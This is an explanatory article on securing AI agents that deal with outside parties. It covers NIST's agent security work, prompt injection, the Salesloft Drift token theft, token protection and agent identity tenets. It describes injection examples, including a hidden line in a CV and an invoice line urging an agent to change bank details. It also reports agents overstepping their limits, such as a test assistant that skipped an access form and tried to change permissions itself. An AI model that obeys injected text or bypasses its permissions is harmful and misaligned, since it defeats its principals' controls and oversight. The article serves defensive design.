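# Securing AI agents that deal with outside parties and connected systems: reference architectures and voluntary practice guides

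## AI agents, their counterparties and the guides written for them

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human supervision. A tool is any program the model can operate, such as a web browser, a mailbox, a company database or a payment service. Agents now write code, fill in web forms and complete purchases, and much of this work brings them into contact with people and systems that their owners do not control. Engineers, companies and governments have begun to write designs and guides for securing these interactions, many of which are voluntary.

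The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put forward a fairly concrete one in January 2026. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), in which NIST's AI center asked the public for advice, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives the model its tools. The request covers only agents that can change "external state", meaning they can make persistent changes outside the agent system itself, and it excludes ordinary chatbots.

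When a chatbot misjudges a supplier's price, its user can still notice the bad answer, but an agent that can reach the order system places the order. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, wrote in its reply to the call that someone who manipulates an agent gets a bad action rather than the bad answer a chatbot would give. Speed also matters. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the reply from the AI company Perplexity, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that desktop computers give human users broad privileges on the assumption that most of them mean well, that audits deter many of the others, and that people work slowly. The last assumption does not hold for an agent with the same privileges, because it works at machine speed.

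### The five kinds of counterparty

Question 4(c) of the call concerns the risks of an agent's dealings with "counterparties". In business the word means the other side of a deal. NIST uses it for anyone or anything outside the agent system that the agent deals with, and lists five kinds:

1. People who are not using the agent directly. A customer emails a company, and an agent sorts the inbox. The customer may not know that the agent exists.
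2. Digital resources, including web services, servers and legacy systems. An agent looks up train times on a railway's website.
3. Mechanical systems, machinery and internet-connected devices. An agent turns down the heating in an office through a smart thermostat.
4. Authentication mechanisms, operating-system access, source-code access and similar ways into a network. An agent logs in to the store where a company keeps its program code.
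5. Other AI agents. A traveller's agent asks a hotel's booking agent for a late checkout.

A login service is an unusual counterparty because it has no interests. It probably belongs on the list because the access an agent gets there determines what the agent can do elsewhere. The kinds of counterparty also overlap in practice. A shop's website is a digital resource, but strangers write its reviews, so a trustworthy site can contain untrustworthy text. Li and colleagues therefore count as possible attackers both the operators of web pages and anyone who can write an email, post or review that an agent will read.

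Anthropic answered NIST's question 4(c), although it was not among the nine questions NIST prioritized for respondents with little time. The company wrote that third-party services supply most of what an agent observes and carry out most of what it decides, so most of the places where an attacker can reach an agent are in those services. It called the security norms for connecting agents to them underdeveloped.

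### A purchasing agent, as an illustration

In an invented example of these contacts, a manufacturer of garden pumps needs 4,000 bearings, and its purchasing manager tells an agent to buy them for no more than $10,000. The agent reads an emailed quote from a supplier's salesperson for $2.60 a bearing, or $10,400 in all. It bargains with the supplier's own sales agent and gets the price down to $2.40, or $9,600. It then enters the order in the manufacturer's order system and pays the invoice when it arrives. The manufacturer is the agent's principal, the organization on whose behalf it acts.

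Something from an outsider comes in at every step:

| Step | Counterparty | What comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the quote | The supplier's salesperson | Text, including any that a human reader would not see; claims about price, stock and delivery |
| Bargaining | The supplier's sales agent | A credential meant to prove that it acts for the supplier; more text; claims such as a rival buyer's higher offer |
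| Updating the order system | The order system and its login service | Supplier's text, copied into the order record, where other programs may read it later |
| Paying | The payment service | The supplier's claim that the account number on the invoice is its own |

Text, credentials and claims need separate checks. The supplier's sales agent can have a genuine credential and send messages with no hidden text, and still promise bearings that the supplier does not have.

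### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization determines what that party may do. When the sales agent starts the negotiation, the manufacturer's software has to authenticate it, because anybody can send a message with the supplier's name on it. The software then has to apply the right permissions, which let the sales agent make offers but not look up the manufacturer's $10,000 ceiling. The order system has to run the same two checks on the purchasing agent before it accepts a $9,600 order.

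Programs often identify themselves with an access token, a credential that they present to use a service. A token's scope is the set of actions it permits, and its audience is the service that may accept it. The purchasing agent's token for the order system could have a scope that lets it create orders but not change suppliers' bank details, and an audience of the order system alone, so the bank would not accept it. These limits matter most if the token is stolen, because many services accept a token from anyone who presents it. An integration is a standing connection between systems. An administrator sets one up by connecting the agent to the order system once, so that the agent can work overnight with nobody logging in.

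To show how narrow such limits could be, Anthropic says that an agent that has to pay bills does not need to be able to pay just anyone. The company adds that support for limits this specific is uneven in today's protocols.

To delegate is to give an agent some of one's authority, and the agent may pass part of it on. The purchasing manager delegates to the purchasing agent, which might ask a freight agent to book a truck. How much authority the freight agent should then have is an open problem. Anthropic reports that companies in regulated industries want to know which permissions a second agent inherits, and whether it hands the first agent's credentials to a third. Li and colleagues also describe implicit delegation, in which one agent indirectly triggers another's actions with no clear chain of authorization. For example, the freight agent might find a draft order in a shared folder and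 book a truck for it, though nobody had approved the purchase. The standards agency has a separate project on agent identity and authorization.

Even perfect answers to these questions would not cover every case. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with no access to email that discovers it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The agent has permission to use the calendar and is pursuing its user's goal, and no attacker is involved.

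### Text that works as an instruction

Prompt injection is the placing of text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. Unlike Anthropic and Perplexity, David C does not sell an agent. In the illustration, the supplier's quote could carry a hidden line telling automated readers that the manufacturer no longer requires a second quote.

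Prompt injection is possible because the developer's instructions and the outsider's text reach the model as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text, not credentials), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. It looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the form's contents to the database so that it can never run them as a command. David C argues that language models have no inherent separation between instructions and other text to enforce, and that prompt injection may never be fixed as thoroughly.

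Developers mark who each part of the sequence comes from, and they train models to give the developers' part priority. But the markers end up in the same sequence as everything else, as Li and colleagues explain, so the model learns this priority but the software does not enforce it.

Filters for suspicious text help less than their accuracy suggests. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 incoming documents, 10 carry an injection. A filter that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents raises about 109 alarms, of which only 9 are real. Li and colleagues consider this base-rate problem a major obstacle, because an agent that discards every flagged document soon becomes much less useful.

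The damage an injection does depends on the authority the agent already has. A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy*, by Norm Hardy (1988), describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

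Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. He proposed using capabilities, each a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would use the user's capability to write the user's output and its own to write the statistics.

The purchasing agent is in a similar position to that compiler. The supplier cannot change the bank details in the manufacturer's records, but if the agent can, a sentence in the invoice may be enough to make it do so. David C thinks the language model is the harder case, an "inherently confusable deputy", because a programmer can repair the compiler's fault but can only reduce the model's. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of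 that party. An agent reading the quote could then do only what the supplier may do, which is to make an offer. The manufacturer would need another component, or a person, to place the order, which would make the agent less convenient.

A policy check can do part of that work. Ordinary software outside the AI model decides whether a proposed action is allowed. Li and colleagues want at least one such layer in every agent system, and their examples include lists of permitted tools and rate limits on sensitive operations. For the pump maker, the check could block any payment that is above $10,000 or goes to an account missing from an approved list, whatever the agent had read. It would not stop an agent from picking the more expensive of two equally good suppliers if the payment stayed under the limit. Li and colleagues count that outcome as a security failure too, a loss of integrity, even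 though nobody has stolen anything.

### Architectures, protocols, control lists, guides and rules

A reference architecture is a reusable design that specifies a system's components, the connections between them and where each security check goes. *Reference Architecture Description* (2010), from the US Department of Defense (DoD), divides it into five elements: a strategic purpose, principles, technical positions (the standards to follow), patterns (general models of how the parts relate) and a vocabulary. Engineers turn it into a solution architecture by replacing the abstract parts with real ones. A reference architecture for purchasing agents might put a policy check between any agent and any payment service, while the pump maker's solution architecture would specify the product that does the checking and the server it runs on. DoD surveyed existing definitions and found that the term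 is used loosely, so a document called a reference architecture may be anything from a detailed blueprint to a general sketch.

A technical protocol specifies the messages that two programs exchange, so that products from different makers can work together. Li and colleagues discuss the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other. They judge that the security provisions of both mainly cover authentication and protecting messages in transit, and do not yet settle delegation or how to manage privileges across agents.

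A list of controls is a catalog of safeguards. The usual American one is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, last amended in August 2025. An auditor can use such a list to check whether each safeguard is in place, but the engineer has to work out how the safeguards fit together in one purchasing system.

A practice guide gives worked examples. NIST describes its own series, SP 1800, as "how to" guides with enough detail on components and configuration for others to replicate the solution. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) is a finished example. Zero trust is an approach to security in which nobody gets access merely by being inside the company network, and software evaluates each request on its merits. The team worked with 24 technology companies to build 19 working examples in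 laboratories. The guide maps these examples to SP 800-53 and also includes a general reference architecture, so the two types of document can overlap. The companies volunteered their products, and the guide carries a disclaimer that these products are not necessarily the best available.

A binding rule is a statute, regulation or contract that obliges someone to act. The obligation comes from outside the technical document. According to NIST, statutes and government policies determine whether US federal agencies must follow a publication in the SP 800 series or are only encouraged to. Companies may use NIST's *Special Publication 800-53B*, which sets out baseline selections from the catalog, "on a voluntary basis". The same safeguards can therefore be compulsory for a government department and optional for the pump maker, until a large customer writes them into a contract. A document's wording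 does not show whether it is binding. In the zero trust guide, "shall" marks what a reader must do to conform to the publication, but no law requires the reader to conform.

The pump maker can judge each of these documents by asking what its design checks, what it leaves unchecked and who has to comply. The designs in the zero trust guide, for example, check each access request and monitor activity continuously. A purchasing agent acting on a hidden instruction would still present a valid token and request something within its scope, so the access check would probably allow the request, and only the monitoring might catch it. The guide has no statutory authority, though Borchert and colleagues note that some organizations are required to adopt zero trust anyway.

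## The Salesloft Drift breach: stolen integration tokens

In August 2025, attackers used valid tokens stolen from Salesloft, a sales software company, to copy records from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce is a service in which companies keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. Salesloft owns an AI chat agent called Drift, which its customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts through standing integrations that used OAuth, a standard that lets a program act in another service by presenting a token instead of a person's password.

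### How the attackers reached the tokens

The intrusion began months earlier, at Salesloft. According to the company's statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, someone had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June 2025. The intruders downloaded the contents of several code repositories, added a guest user and looked around the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account or the AWS environment, or why the tokens were there.

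*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that the attackers used the tokens on Salesforce accounts from August 8 until at least August 18. On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token for Salesforce. Salesloft at first said, wrongly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28 Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for the Drift Email integration and had used them on August 9 to read a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts.

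### What they took, and from how many companies

The attackers targeted four kinds of Salesforce record: accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They counted the records of each kind and then exported large volumes of them. The user records included names, email addresses and phone numbers. Larsen and colleagues think the attackers mainly wanted credentials, because they later searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. A support case can easily contain a password that somebody pasted in while asking for help. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's note to clients, some affected companies believe the attackers wanted contact and support information for later attacks.

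Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. This figure is usually given as the number of victims, but it is not a count of confirmed thefts. Exposure also varied considerably between companies. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, investigated although nobody had notified it, and found that its Salesforce data was untouched but the Drift Email integration had exposed one email account.

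### An attack that went around the model

The attackers queried Salesforce from their own scripts and didn't have to deceive Drift's AI model. The queries succeeded because the tokens were genuine and Drift's customers had already approved the access. A prompt injection filter would have had no prompts to inspect, and a policy check inside Drift would have failed because the requests never passed through Drift. Only a check on Salesforce's side could have caught them. The case also differs from Hardy's compiler, which misused its own authority on a user's behalf, because the attackers took Drift's authority and used it themselves.

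The breach had so many victims because the supplier of an agent has to keep a working credential for each customer so that the agent can act for them around the clock. Suppose the pump maker and 699 other companies connect the same supplier's chat agent to their customer records. A thief would need 700 break-ins to attack the companies separately, but only one to get access to all of them through the supplier's token store. The pump maker could guard its own passwords perfectly and still have its records stolen, because it can't inspect the supplier's store or make it more secure.

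A customer may also have connected the agent to several services. Google eventually advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Attackers could then use any passwords in the stolen records to get into systems that had never been connected to Drift.

### Short lifetimes

A stolen access token with a short lifetime soon becomes useless. But an integration has to keep working after the token expires, so OAuth programs usually use a refresh token, a second credential that they exchange for a new access token. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft US government guide, describes refresh tokens as a way to extend sessions. A thief who steals a refresh token can also use it to extend a session.

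The size of the effect can be calculated for a hypothetical case in which an attacker steals a newly issued access token and starts using it at once, and the companies revoke all tokens 12 days (288 hours) later. In the Drift breach, the same amount of time passed between the first known use of the tokens on Salesforce and their revocation.

| Lifetime of the access token | Access with the access token alone | Access with the refresh token as well |
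|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 288 hours | 288 hours |
| One hour | 1 hour | 288 hours |

Without revocation, the 90-day token would have worked for 2,160 hours. For 700 customers, the shorter lifetime cuts total exposure from 201,600 customer-hours to 700 if the attacker cannot renew the tokens or take new ones from the store. The last column assumes that the refresh token stays valid for all 12 days and that the attacker has any secret the supplier must present to renew tokens.

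The Drift case was probably close to the last column, because The Hacker News reports that the attackers stole refresh tokens too. If so, short-lived access tokens alone would have made little difference. Hours are also a crude measure of harm, because a script could take a lot of data in a single hour. One of the queries that Google published could return up to 10,000 support cases at once.

### Narrow scope and restricted audience

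A narrower scope would have reduced the loss but not prevented the breach. Larsen and colleagues say that in the email thefts, the attackers could reach only the accounts within a company that someone had specifically set up to work with Drift. In Salesforce, the tokens opened four broad classes of record. Some customers may have needed all four for their chat agent, but a customer that used Drift only to record sales inquiries could presumably have denied it access to support cases, where passwords were more likely to turn up.

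Restricting the audience would have done nothing here, because the attackers presented Salesforce tokens to Salesforce.

### Tokens bound to a key

IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, calls a token that works for any holder a bearer token. The alternative is to tie each token to a cryptographic key. One method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an internet standard set out by Fett (2023), in *OAuth DPoP*. It works as follows:

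1. The client (in this case, the agent's software) has a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. The server that issues the token binds it to the public key.
3. With each request, the client sends the token and a short-lived proof signed with the private key. NHIMG, a group that covers the identities of machines and software, explains that the proof relates to the particular request, including the web address and the access token.
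4. The receiving service checks the signature, and checks that the key is the one to which the token is bound.

A thief who has the token but not the private key fails at the last step. DPoP can bind refresh tokens in the same way, which closes the gap that short lifetimes leave open. Of the defences discussed here, only bound tokens could have stopped the Drift thefts outright, and only if the attackers could not reach the private keys. If Drift had kept keys and tokens together in its AWS environment, the attackers might have taken both. A supplier can instead keep the key in a device or service that signs proofs but never releases the key. An intruder would then have to operate from inside the supplier's systems, where the supplier is more likely to notice.

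Both ends of a connection have to support the method, so a customer cannot switch it on alone. NHIMG recommends DPoP for browsers and mobile apps. It prefers mutual TLS for links between servers, such as Drift's link to Salesforce. In mutual TLS, each side proves its identity with a certificate when the connection opens.

### Revocation and logs

Revoking the tokens ended the Salesforce thefts, but it came 12 days after the thefts began and two days after the last activity Google had dated. Revocation also has to cover every service. Google did not confirm that the email tokens had been stolen until August 28, eight days after the Salesforce revocation, and it revoked them in response. If the companies had exchanged warnings faster, the email part of the breach might have been shorter.

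Self-contained tokens can be hard to revoke. Each carries its own signed data, so a service can check it without contacting the server that issued it, and may keep accepting it after the issuer has revoked it. Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that system-wide revocation is not always possible for such tokens. A short lifetime matters more for them because they expire even if the service never receives a revocation notice.

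Logs could have revealed the breach but not prevented it, though an early alarm would have let the companies revoke the tokens sooner. The attackers deleted their query jobs from Salesforce, but the logs were unaffected, and Google told customers to search them for unusual activity by the Drift connection and for the queries it had run. Some requests came through Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts. An integration that normally connects from its supplier's servers has little reason to use Tor, so an automatic alert for Tor connections might have caught the attackers within days. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that in many real token compromises, monitoring account activity and examining logs were the only ways to detect the attack.

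### The federal guide to protecting tokens

On September 15, 2026, NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the final version of Galluzzo and Regenscheid's guide as NIST Interagency Report 8587. The guide responds to an executive order of June 2025, two months before the Drift thefts. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) traces it to two earlier attacks. In the first, part of a 2020 supply-chain intrusion, attackers forged login credentials at thousands of organizations. In the second, foreign attackers forged tokens with a signing key that had leaked from a company's consumer service, and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency.

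The agencies divide the work between the two sides of a cloud contract. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* sets out the division:

- Cloud providers protect the servers that issue tokens and the keys that sign them, and give customers security settings to choose from.
- Customers configure those settings, decide who gets access and review the permissions they have granted.
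- Both sides work together to revoke access, share warnings and investigate incidents.

Mascellino reports that, under the guidelines, access tokens should last no more than an hour, every token must specify its audience, and nobody may write tokens to logs. For the most sensitive systems, providers should replace signing keys at least every 90 days. The agencies received nearly 250 public comments on the draft, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines*, and then relaxed some of it. For example, the draft required special hardware for signing in high-impact systems, but the final version also accepts other ways of isolating the signing process.

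Much of this guidance would not have stopped the Drift attackers. They forged nothing, so the rules on signing keys would not have affected them, and the one-hour limit would have helped only if they could not renew their tokens. The customers' duty to review permissions is more relevant, since a customer might have noticed that a chat agent could read every support case. The shared duty to pass on warnings is also more relevant, given how late the email tokens came to light. Help Net Security says the guide also covers protections against the reuse of stolen tokens, which is what DPoP is for.

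The two-sided division of work fits awkwardly here, however, because each integration involved three parties: Salesforce held the data, the customer approved the connection, and Drift kept the token. Drift was a cloud provider to its customers, but it was also a client of Salesforce acting on their behalf. An example table in the draft assigns secure storage for secrets to the provider and management of an application's secrets to the customer. But neither the customer nor Salesforce could have managed a token inside Drift's AWS environment. The practical remedy is probably a contract in which the agent's supplier promises to protect the tokens and report a theft quickly.

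The guide mainly covers tokens digitally signed with a private key, so it largely excludes integrations that use other kinds, such as random strings that the issuing server looks up. Conformance is voluntary unless a policy or agreement requires it, according to Biometric Update. The guide is intended for federal agencies and their cloud providers, although Galluzzo says any organization that uses tokens can draw on it. NIST and CISA want organizations to apply the same protections to AI agents' tokens, but the guide doesn't cover the wider risks of agents' access. The two agencies are still developing guidelines for those risks, according to Mascellino.

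## NIST's project on agent identity and authorization

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has a project on how an organization can tell which agent is making a request, on whose behalf, and with what permission. The NCCoE builds example security systems from commercial products.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper released on February 5, proposed the project and asked for comments by April 2. It drew more than 600 responses. In a talk covered by Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote both this paper and the token guide, put the number at about 650, most of them with dozens of pages of attachments. He said that standards are normally much more mature when the center starts this kind of work.

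Two blog posts followed. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published on August 27, criticizes five common practices. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on October 27, sets out ten tenets. Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization.

The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives its status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The page links to a summary of the comments and to an online resource hub, where the center will release material and take feedback on a rolling basis. A company can currently read a concept paper, the comment summary and two posts. The center has yet to carry out the planned laboratory demonstrations or produce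 the final practice guide, which will be part of the SP 1800 series and include architectures and build details, so the pump maker has NIST's advice on agent identity but no NIST design to copy yet.

### What the concept paper proposes

Booth and colleagues suggest three uses of agents that the center could demonstrate:

- Office work. Agents manage calendars, draft policy documents and recommend decisions, for which they need access to several sources of data.
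- Security. Agents analyse security information and either recommend a response or carry it out. The risk is higher because the data is sensitive.
- Software development. Agents work in the automated pipelines that build and release programs.

The purchasing agent is closest to the first. The center may start with the third, since the FedScoop opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the center outlined a demonstration in a software development setting.

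The paper also lists five areas of work. Identification would let access software distinguish agents from people. Authorization covers how agents get permissions and how software enforces them. Delegation links an agent to a particular user, and logging links each action to the agent that took it. Tracking data flows, the last area, means recording where prompts and other inputs came from so that a policy can take their origin into account. This area is the most relevant to counterparties. If the order system had a record that an account number came from an emailed invoice, it could block the number from being copied into the supplier's record.

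For these purposes the paper proposes standards that mostly exist already. Three of them do most of the work:

- OAuth 2.0, the standard behind Drift's integrations, would carry permission from one system to another in tokens of limited scope.
- SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives a running program a cryptographic identity. Software such as SPIRE, which implements the framework, first checks facts about the program, such as which machine it is running on. The program can then prove what it is without a password stored in a file.
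- Attribute-based access control decides requests by the properties of the requester and of the thing requested, instead of by name or job title. The paper's candidate is Next Generation Access Control, which represents the rules as a graph of users, objects and their attributes.

The pump maker could use the last of these to write a rule letting any agent marked "purchasing" create an order of up to $10,000 with any supplier marked "approved". If the company had a dispute with a supplier, an administrator would change one attribute to stop every purchasing agent from ordering from that supplier.

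Respondents disagreed about whether such standards are enough. Galluzzo said the community is split between adapting existing standards and replacing them, with more people in favour of adapting. NIST also favours adapting them in its August post. In a comment under the post, a writer from Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, argued that an agent inherits every weakness of the organization running it, including weaknesses in its operators and its handling of keys. When agents from several organizations work together, each organization has to trust all the others' arrangements. The argument is strongest for dealings between organizations, which were mostly outside the concept paper's scope.

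### Agents from outside

According to the paper, the first phase will focus on agents inside an enterprise, where the enterprise can control them and see what they do. It will not address "external agents from untrusted sources".

That covers the purchasing agent's access to the manufacturer's order system but leaves out the supplier's sales agent. It also leaves out half of what the purchasing agent does, because to the supplier, the purchasing agent is the external one. If both companies followed the eventual guide, each would know what its own agent was permitted to do, but the guide would not tell either how to check the other's agent. The project addresses the supplier's emails and web pages only indirectly, through the data-flow work and two questions to the public about preventing prompt injection and limiting the damage afterwards.

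NIST has since widened the project to include consumer uses, which Galluzzo described as one of its early decisions, and the tenets cover them too. This brings back part of the excluded problem, because an online shop has little or no control over the agents its customers send. If a customer has given an agent a password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from a human. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is looking at authenticators for agents that are tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. A customer's agent is an easier case than a stranger's, since the shop already has an account for the customer.

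### Five practices that NIST criticizes

The August post draws on the public comments and discussions with people in the industry. Most of the complaints in it are decades old, but NIST says agents are reviving them.

Employees give agents their personal or company passwords, and afterwards nobody can prove whether the employee or the agent made a transaction. Banks and hospitals need such proof. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates them. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says an agent should act as itself whether it works for the business or for one person. When it works for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both the person and the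 agent are permitted to do.

Developers also give agents long-lived API keys, often because this is the fastest way to get a prototype running. An API key is a fixed string that a program presents to use a service. Anyone who finds the string can use it, and NIST says such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Remedies include short lifetimes and DPoP. Thakker also warns against storing a refresh token in the same place as a short-lived token, a warning the Drift breach seems to support.

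The third practice is giving agents broad access. An agent with a general goal may try many ways to reach it, and NIST warns that one with wide permissions could delete an entire dataset in the process. A developer describes a milder case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. Although nobody had attacked the assistant or told it to do so, within seconds it skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly.

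Many employees run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts. An agent can then do whatever the employee can do there, and its actions appear in the records as the employee's. Agents that run on individual laptops are also hard to keep in a central list. NIST expects people to keep running agents locally because developers like working this way, and it recommends confining the agents, for example in a container that restricts what they can access.

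NIST's fifth complaint is about relying too heavily on human approval, because a person who has to approve everything stops reading the requests. The post compares this to an attack in which someone with a stolen password sends login prompts to the owner's phone until the owner approves one. It gives no figures for agents.

Suppose the pump maker's agents send the purchasing manager 200 approval requests a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. In 20 working days she gets 4,000 requests, 4 of them harmful. Assume she catches 90% of the harmful requests she sees if she spends 30 seconds on each request, but only 10% if she spends 3. In the last row of the table, ordinary software handles the routine requests and sends her the 10 riskiest each day. Over the 20 days, these include 3 of the 4 harmful ones.

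| What the manager does | Time per day | Harmful requests caught, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 200 carefully | 100 minutes | 3.6 |
| Clicks through all 200 | 10 minutes | 0.4 |
| Reads the 10 riskiest carefully | 5 minutes | 2.7 |

The first row looks best, but few managers would spend 100 minutes a day on it for long, so the realistic alternative to the third row is the second. Sending her only the riskiest requests doesn't require very good selection. At these rates, it catches more than clicking through everything as long as the software picks out more than about 11% of the harmful requests. This assumes she still reads carefully when she sees only 10 requests a day, which seems likely.

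NIST mentions having the person approve a "flight plan" of the agent's actions in advance as another way to reduce the number of requests. It also warns about agents that ask people for information instead of approval. An agent that can ask how to complete a task can ask for a password too, and someone in the habit of answering may supply it.

Guidance alone may not change these habits, because each is the easy option. NIST acknowledges that, for consumers, the secure path will also have to be the easy path.

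### The ten tenets

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes the tenets together instead of one by one. It reports these requirements:

- Every agent has its own identity, separate from those of its users and of the systems it serves. An investigator can trace it back to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
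- What the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A record of its actions is tamper-evident, so that any later change is detectable, and the agent cannot alter it.

The article also lists delegation and deterministic access decisions among the protections. When access decisions are deterministic, the same request under the same rules always gets the same result. A language model cannot be relied on for this, so a policy check should make the decision.

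Together, these requirements reverse the five practices. For example, an agent with its own identity does not need an employee's password, and temporary access rules out permanent keys. The requirements also reflect NIST's position, quoted by Biometric Update, that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Training a model to behave well does not replace external limits on it.

An organization is supposed to apply the tenets according to the risk of what its agents do, where they run and which data and tools they can use. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not completely meet the tenets, so no organization can fully apply all ten yet. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, described a similar gap in its response to NIST's separate call for advice on agent security. It wrote that people expect fine-grained results from identity systems, but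 the systems are still maturing.

### One order, from registration to revocation

The steps below illustrate how the requirements would fit together for the purchasing agent's order for 4,000 bearings. They combine the tenets with the standards in the concept paper and the August post.

1. Registration. Before the agent does anything, the manufacturer enters it in a registry with its own identifier, the name of the manager responsible for it and a list of its tools. Another standard in the concept paper, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, can create a matching account in the order system.
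2. Authentication. SPIRE checks the server on which the agent is running and gives it a short-lived cryptographic identity. The agent presents this identity whenever it contacts one of the manufacturer's systems.
3. Delegation. The agent settles on $9,600 with the supplier and asks for a token to place the order. An extension called OAuth Token Exchange puts both the agent's identity and the manager's in the token. A second extension, Rich Authorization Requests, describes exactly what the token permits: one order for 4,000 bearings, from this supplier, for no more than $9,600.
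4. Decision. Policy software checks that the supplier is on the approved list and that the total is under the $10,000 ceiling. The order system then accepts the order once.
5. Human approval. When the invoice arrives, the manager confirms the payment by touching a security key. As the developer who tested the access assistant points out, a confirmation means nothing if the agent can press the button itself, so for risky actions it should require something the agent cannot produce.
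6. Record. The log shows that the agent placed the order on the manager's authority, and the agent has no means of editing the log.
7. Expiry and revocation. The order token expires. If the manufacturer later retires the agent, it revokes the agent's identity in every system at once.

Agents are harder to register than employees, whose accounts are opened when they are hired and closed when they leave. Pankit Desai, head of the security company Sequretek, says in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that a developer can create, change or delete an agent inside an application without involving the central identity system. The company may then have no record of the agent, which would leave it unable to revoke the agent's identity.

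Agents are also easy to copy, and some exist for only a few seconds. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, identified these difficulties. The group abandoned a plan to extend its framework for human identity risks to agents and wrote a separate one. If the pump maker runs ten copies of its purchasing agent under one identity, it can't tell which copy placed a bad order, and it can't shut down that copy alone. It can do both if each copy has its own identity, but then it has ten registrations to maintain.

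Kantara describes two further risks that arise later in an agent's life. One is an orphaned identity, which remains active after its agent has gone. The other is "identity drift", which occurs when an agent's capabilities change but the trust and permissions it was given do not. If the manufacturer gave the purchasing agent a new tool for booking freight, the registry entry would be out of date, and permissions that were safe before might no longer be.

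### Why a confused deputy takes several tenets

Suppose the supplier's invoice contains a hidden line telling the agent to replace the bank account in the supplier's record. The agent is now a potential confused deputy. According to Biometric Update, stopping such an attack takes delegation, least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), policy separation and deterministic access decisions in combination. Removing them one at a time shows why:

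| Missing protection | How the hidden line could still succeed |
|---|---|
| Delegation | The agent uses a shared administrator account, which can change any record, and the order system cannot tell whose task it is doing |
| Least privilege | The manager may change bank details, so the agent acting for her may do so too |
| Policy separation | The agent can edit the access rules, and it first gives itself the permission it lacks |
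| Deterministic decisions | A second AI model judges whether the change is reasonable, and the text of the invoice persuades that model as well |

With all four in place, the attack fails even if the hidden line deceives the agent, because the token covers an order but not bank details, the agent cannot widen its scope, and nothing written in the invoice affects the answer.

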